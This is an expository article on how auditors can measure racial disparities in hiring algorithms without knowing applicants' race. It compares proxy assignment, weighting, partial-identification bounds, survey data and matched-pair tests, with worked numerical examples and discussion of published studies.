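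Weighting gives the right answer if the employer selects both groups at the same rate within each cell. Chen and colleagues proved that otherwise, with enough data, the estimated selection rate for group $u$ misses the true one by

$$-\,\frac{E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{1}\{A=u\},\ \hat Y \mid X)\big]}{P(A=u)},$$

where $X$ stands for the proxies (surname and address) and $\mathbf{1}\{A=u\}$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The covariance measures how far membership and selection go together among people who share the same proxy values. In a cell where a share $b$ belongs to group B, it equals $b(1-b)$ times the difference between group B's selection rate and group A's.

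Suppose the score penalises a dialect, so that group B's rate is 20 points lower than group A's within each cell. The rates for groups B and A are 36% and 56% in cell 1, and 34% and 54% in cell 2. The cell totals stay the same, but the true overall rates are 35.6% for group B and 54.4% for group A, a ratio of 0.65. The covariance for group B is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times (-0.20) = -0.032$ in each cell. Dividing by group B's half share of the pool shows that the estimate is 6.4 points too high for group B, and by the same reasoning it is 6.4 points too low for group A. Perfectly accurate probabilities would not have prevented this error, because a surname and an address don't reveal how someone writes.

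A 20-point difference within cells is large. If it were 5.6 points, as in the earlier dialect example, the true ratio would be 0.81, and assignment's answer of 0.80 would be nearly right by luck, because assignment makes two kinds of error that can cancel. First, it counts the 200 members of group A in cell 1 as group B, and does the reverse in cell 2, which hides differences within cells. Second, it treats the whole difference *between* cells as a difference between groups. In an extreme example from Chen and colleagues, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood that is 70% group A and nobody in a poor one that is 70% group B. The true gap is 40 points, but assignment gives 100.

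Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using the racial mix of each applicant's census tract as the only proxy. Assignment overstated how much more often white applicants got loans than Black and Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated it. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in tracts where their own group predominated than elsewhere, and assignment estimates each group's approval rate from such tracts. Raising the probability threshold for assignment from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. Chen and colleagues warn that the lower threshold gave a more accurate estimate only because opposite errors happened to offset each other.

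A third approach, developed by McCartan and colleagues and described by Xin and colleagues, reverses the assumption behind weighting. It assumes that a surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and location who are alike in the other recorded respects. If the two cells above are two sets of surnames in one town, this means the employer selects each group at the same rate in both cells. Solving $0.8b + 0.2a = 0.4$ and $0.2b + 0.8a = 0.5$ gives selection rates of 36.7% for group B and 53.3% for group A, a ratio of 0.69. That is close to the truth in the dialect example, because the penalty depended much more on group than on cell. It could be badly wrong if a program reacts to names themselves, or if people of one race with different surnames tend to speak differently.

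### The range the data allow

The same cell totals have produced ratios of 0.80, 0.875 and 0.69. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) use partial identification, which means calculating every value that the data permit rather than choosing one.

Each cell is a two-by-two table of group against decision. The auditor knows the row and column totals but none of the four entries, and one entry is free to vary. If a share $b$ of the cell belongs to group B and the employer selects a share $s$ of the cell, the share who both belong to group B and are selected lies between

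$$\max(0,\ b+s-1) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(b,\ s).$$

In cell 1, at least 200 of the 400 selected people must belong to group B, because group A has only 200 members there. At most, all 400 do. In cell 2 the number is between 0 and 200. Adding the cells gives the limits for the whole pool:

| | Selected from group B | Selected from group A | Selection rates, B and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable to group B | 200 | 700 | 20% and 70% |
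| Most favourable to group B | 600 | 300 | 60% and 30% |

The true gap could be anything from 50 points against group B to 30 points in its favour. Adding more applicants would not narrow this range, because the calculation already treats the cell totals as known exactly. Kallus and colleagues show how to add a margin for sampling error. They also proved that the gap has a single possible value only if, in every cell, either all applicants belong to the same group or all receive the same decision.

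Their results on mortgages were discouraging. They took 14,903 applications from people with incomes up to $100,000 and used county, income or both as proxies for race. Every range contained the true gap, but all were wide and none excluded zero. Adding income to county hardly helped. They also tested a formula that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, on data from 4,891 patients. The proxies included genetic variants closely related to both race and the right dose, and the ranges were much narrower. Employers don't have comparable data on applicants, and few people would want them to collect it.

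### What narrows the range

Better information about applicants' groups narrows the range of possible gaps. If the cells were 95% and 5% group B instead of 80% and 20%, with the same numbers selected, the gap would lie between zero and 20 points against group B. The auditor could then rule out any advantage for group B, but not a selection-rate ratio of 0.64.

Weighting is also correct when the proxies fully determine the decision. A program's output depends only on its inputs, so if the proxies include all of them, two applicants with identical proxies get the same result, and the covariance in Chen and colleagues' theorem is zero. But the auditor needs to know what share of people with each combination of inputs belong to group B. The census records surnames and addresses, not dialects or career histories, so the auditor would need a separate sample of people whose groups and full applications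 are both known.

An employer that has such a sample can run its own program on it. In *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) use a sample like this to estimate each group's share of the selected applicants and of the rejected ones. Only the totals need to be right, even if some individuals are mislabelled. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of group B's members and 20% of group A's as group B. If it labels 44% of the selected applicants as group B, the true share $x$ satisfies $0.8x + 0.2(1-x) = 0.44$, so $x$ is 40%. Methods designed to estimate totals outperformed both assignment and weighting in five sets of experiments, including ones where the sample differed from the people under study. Two of the methods measured disparity precisely but were poor at guessing any one person's group, which is an advantage for privacy.

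Assumptions can also narrow the range. If the auditor assumes that the two groups' selection rates within a cell differ by no more than 5 points in either direction, the overall gap in the two-cell example must lie between 2.8 and 9.2 points against group B. Assuming only that the program never favors group B within a cell is weaker and easier to defend. The gap is then at least the 6 points that weighting gives, but it could be as high as 50. Kallus and colleagues instead assumed that the relationship between group and decision changes smoothly with income. That was enough to suggest that white applicants had a higher approval rate than Black applicants or roughly the same one, but not enough to estimate the size of any gap.

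Many employers know the races of the people they hire, even if they never asked applicants, and this information may be more useful than any of the above. Suppose the 900 people selected are hires and 356 of them belong to group B. The employer then only needs to estimate how many applicants belonged to group B, and the probabilities are enough for that. They give an estimate of 1,000, which produces the correct selection rates of 35.6% for group B and 54.4% for the other group. The main weakness is that the estimate relies on census data, which may not reflect who applied. If members of group B were less likely to apply and made up only 800 of the applicants, the true rates would be 44.5% and 45.3%, and the method would show a serious disparity where there was almost none. The method also covers only the whole process from application to hire. To isolate the screening program, the employer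 would need to know the groups of the people the program shortlisted.

### When inferred race enters a regression

Auditors often want to compare applicants with similar experience or qualifications, so they run a regression that includes race as a variable. Xin and colleagues studied what happens when that race is inferred. They took North Carolina voter records for about 1.85 million people in 100 postal areas who had stated their race, and linked them to average car insurance premiums by area, age and sex. They then assigned each voter the most likely race based on surname, first name and address.

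Of the voters labelled Black, 73.9% were Black, but only 64.7% of Black voters received that label, and almost a third were labelled white. The regression therefore compares two racially mixed groups. By stated race, Black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than white voters'. If premiums depended only on race, the people labelled Black would average about $2.08 above the average for white voters, because many of them are white, and the people labelled white would average $0.37 above it, because some of them are Black. The gap between the two labelled groups would then be $1.71 instead of $2.66.

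Xin and colleagues prove that classification errors shrink measured differences between groups in this way if equal numbers of people are misclassified in each direction. They describe the errors between Black and white voters as comparatively balanced, though 140,072 Black voters were labelled white and 82,036 white voters were labelled Black. The measured differences still shrank for every minority group.

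When they ran the regression on actual premiums, however, the gap for voters labelled Black was $3.42, larger than the true one. This happened because the method is more likely to correctly label a Black voter who lives in a mostly Black area, where premiums tended to be higher. The people it labelled Black were therefore disproportionately those who paid most. After controlling for age, sex, and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger by inferred race ($2.27) than by stated race ($1.74). For Hispanic voters, using inferred race made the raw gap slightly too small ($3.32 against $3.55) and the gap with all the controls slightly too large.

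These premiums vary only by area, age and sex, whereas hiring scores vary by individual. The size of the error would therefore differ in hiring, but the mechanism is the same. Inference works best for people with distinctive names in segregated neighbourhoods. An audit based on assigned groups will therefore exaggerate the penalty on the group as a whole if the score penalizes a dialect more common in those neighbourhoods, and it may miss a penalty on something more common among members of the group who live elsewhere. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such audits as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

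### Error rates are harder still

Comparing true positive rates requires knowing who is qualified and which group they belong to. Suppose, unrealistically, that the employer knows how every applicant would have performed. It selected 320 of 400 qualified people in cell 1 and 400 of 500 in cell 2, so the true positive rate is 80% in both. The 180 qualified people it overlooked might all belong to group B, while 600 of the 720 qualified people it selected belong to group A. The rates would then be 40% for group B and 100% for group A. At the other extreme, all 180 belong to group A, and the rates are 100% for group B and 53% for group A.

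In reality the employer knows only how the people it selected turned out. Any number of the 1,100 rejected applicants could have been qualified, so the gap could be anywhere from 87 points against group B to 78 points in its favour. Census data and hiring records together therefore rule out almost nothing about equality of opportunity. A classifier that predicts individuals' groups more accurately does not necessarily give a better estimate of this gap, as Awasthi and colleagues showed in work that Fabris and colleagues summarise.

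Predictive parity is the exception, because an employer that has recorded the groups of the people it hired can calculate it from personnel files without inferring anyone's group. This makes it the easiest criterion to check without applicants' data, but it does not take into account anyone who was turned away.

### Asking applicants

The most direct remedy is to ask applicants, as the UK regulator advises, and to keep their answers from the people making the decision. Some applicants won't answer because they fear the information will count against them. If those who decline have unusual selection rates, leaving them out distorts the result, as in the earlier example of a New York audit.

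Partial non-response harms an audit less than having no answers at all, and an auditor can calculate how much uncertainty it adds. In the two-cell example with the dialect penalty, suppose that 90% of each group answers and that those who answer are typical of their group. Among them, the employer selects 320 of 900 in group B and 490 of 900 in group A. That leaves 200 people of unknown group, of whom 90 were selected. If all 90 belong to group B and the other 110 to group A, the gap is 7 points against group B. If the 90 belong to group A and the 110 to group B, the gap is 27 points. The auditor can therefore say that group B fares worse without assuming anything about the people who didn't answer. With an 80% response rate, the range would include a small advantage for group B, so the auditor could no longer be certain which group fares worse. Reminding non-respondents to answer may therefore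 be more useful than building an elaborate model to infer their groups from their surnames.

Applicants may be more willing to disclose their group to someone other than the employer. Xin and colleagues point to work by the UK government on data intermediaries, trusted organisations that hold demographic data and carry out the comparison. The applicant tells the intermediary her race, the employer sends its decisions, and the intermediary returns only each group's selection rate. Fabris and colleagues mention a proposal by Kilbertus and others (2018) for people to share such data in encrypted form, so that they don't have to trust any single organisation with it.

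Both arrangements reduce one reason for refusing to answer, but neither obliges anyone to take part. Small groups remain a problem because a selection rate can reveal which group a person belongs to. If an intermediary reports that the employer selected one of the two Asian applicants for a job, an employer that knows all its decisions learns something about who those applicants were. Pooling results across many jobs protects people better, but it can hide a program that works badly for one of those jobs.

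### Methods that need no group data

New York's rules also let an employer use test data if it has too few records for a statistically significant audit. The city's guidance, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), requires only an explanation of where the data came from. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors may need test data when, for example, demographic information is missing. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), city officials suggested that the ban on inferring groups applies to an employer's own records but not to test data. However, an impact ratio from test data describes the people in the test, who may write and apply quite differently from the employer's applicants.

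Matched-pair tests are a better use of artificial applications, because their results don't depend on who applies, and they can replace an assumption about what happens within cells. In the earlier dialect example, the penalty left group B 5.6 points behind. If each group uses the dialect at the same rate in both cells, and nothing else separates the groups within a cell, the overall gap is 9.6 points, compared with 6 from weighting alone. This figure omits the effects of any cues that weren't tested.

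Tomar cites several attempts to make a model fair to groups that researchers can't identify. One approach trains the model to do as well as possible for the fraction of people it serves worst, whoever they are. If a protected group makes up at least 30% of applicants, its average loss (the penalty for inaccurate scores) can't exceed the average among the worst-served 30%. Reducing the average loss for that 30% therefore lowers the maximum possible average loss for the protected group.

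The guarantee is weaker than it seems. If each decision is simply right or wrong, a program that is wrong about 12% of all applicants can't be wrong about more than 40% of a group that makes up 30% of them, whatever the training method, because 12 is 40% of 30. The training adds something only when it uses degrees of error, such as the distance between a score and the outcome. The worst-served 30% may also be people with unusual careers or wrongly recorded outcomes, scattered across every group. If supervisors have underrated group B, a model that accurately reproduces their ratings has a low loss for the people it treats unfairly. The method may still be a sensible precaution, but it sets an upper limit on errors and doesn't measure disparity.

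Tomar found that hiding group labels changed the choice of fairness method in 37% of comparisons, less often than rerunning the audit with complete labels did (54%). Tomar still used all the labels to measure the results, so this finding doesn't show that an auditor can do without them.

### What a certificate could mean

Statistics can show an employer at most whether one particular gap is within a chosen tolerance, not that its score is fair. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) separates certifying a violation, which requires strict control of false accusations, from screening, which catches more real problems but raises more false alarms. It leaves missing group data to later research, but the ranges above suggest how to extend the idea. With the 90% survey, every possible gap was between 7 and 27 points against group B. Sampling error aside, an auditor with a tolerance of 5 points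 could certify a violation, while one with a tolerance of 10 points could certify neither a violation nor compliance. With only surnames and addresses, an auditor could not certify compliance even with a tolerance of 40 points.

A hiring program may satisfy demographic parity for inferred groups but not for applicants' actual groups. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a score can be unrelated to people's most likely group and still be related to their actual group. Suppose the employer adjusts its program until it selects 45% of each cell. Assignment and weighting both then give a selection-rate ratio of 1.0. If group B still trails group A by 20 percentage points within each cell, the true selection rates are 38.6% for group B and 51.4% for group A, and the true ratio is 0.75.

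Complete records would not make a general certificate possible either, because of the theorem by Smola and Smola on finite lists of tests. It covers tests that compare the average of some quantity between two groups, such as the share selected or the average years of experience. The proof treats the difference between the groups' distributions of features as an arrow, $\delta$, in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each test is a direction $v$ in that space, and the groups pass it if

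$$\langle v, \delta \rangle = 0,$$

which means that the direction is at right angles to the arrow. If the groups differ at all, the arrow has some length. A test that points along the arrow itself then fails, because $\langle \delta/\lVert\delta\rVert,\ \delta\rangle = \lVert\delta\rVert > 0$. That test can't already be on the list, since every test on the list is at right angles to the arrow. The argument works for a list of any finite length, and it does not require different base rates.

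An auditor who checks qualifications one at a time can miss a difference between groups. In a small example, half of group A has both a certificate and a driving licence and the other half has neither, while half of group B has only the certificate and the other half has only the licence. Each qualification is equally common in both groups, so the auditor finds no difference, but a program that requires both selects half of group A and nobody from group B. A third test, of how many people have both, would complete the list of tests needed to detect any difference in these two qualifications. With 20 yes-or-no features, a complete list needs $2^{20}-1$ tests, about a million, and for free text no finite list is enough. Smola and Smola accept that a finite list can certify a limited class of criteria, such as all weighted sums of ten given features.

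They also show that the largest difference a list of tests can miss shrinks as the list grows, if the tests follow the main ways the data vary. On the COMPAS records, the remaining difference was too small to measure after the two best tests. The theorem rules out certainty, but does not show that a short, well-chosen list misses much in practice.

A more basic objection is that not every difference between groups is unfair. A failed test might show only that one group prefers a different font. Passing every such test would require the groups to be identical in every recorded respect, which is impossible and isn't what people mean by fair hiring. Smola and Smola partly concede this. Their framework leaves out causal definitions of fairness and the principle of treating similar individuals similarly. They want people to choose criteria deliberately for each setting, and suggest that equal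 selection rates may matter most in hiring.

The theorem does show that even if a score passes all our tests, we can't conclude that the groups' data contain no further difference. A further difference matters only if the score responds to it and the job doesn't justify that response. If the failed test shows that group B's applications contain more of a certain dialect, a matched-pair test can show whether the dialect lowers an application's score, and nobody needs to know an applicant's race to run it.
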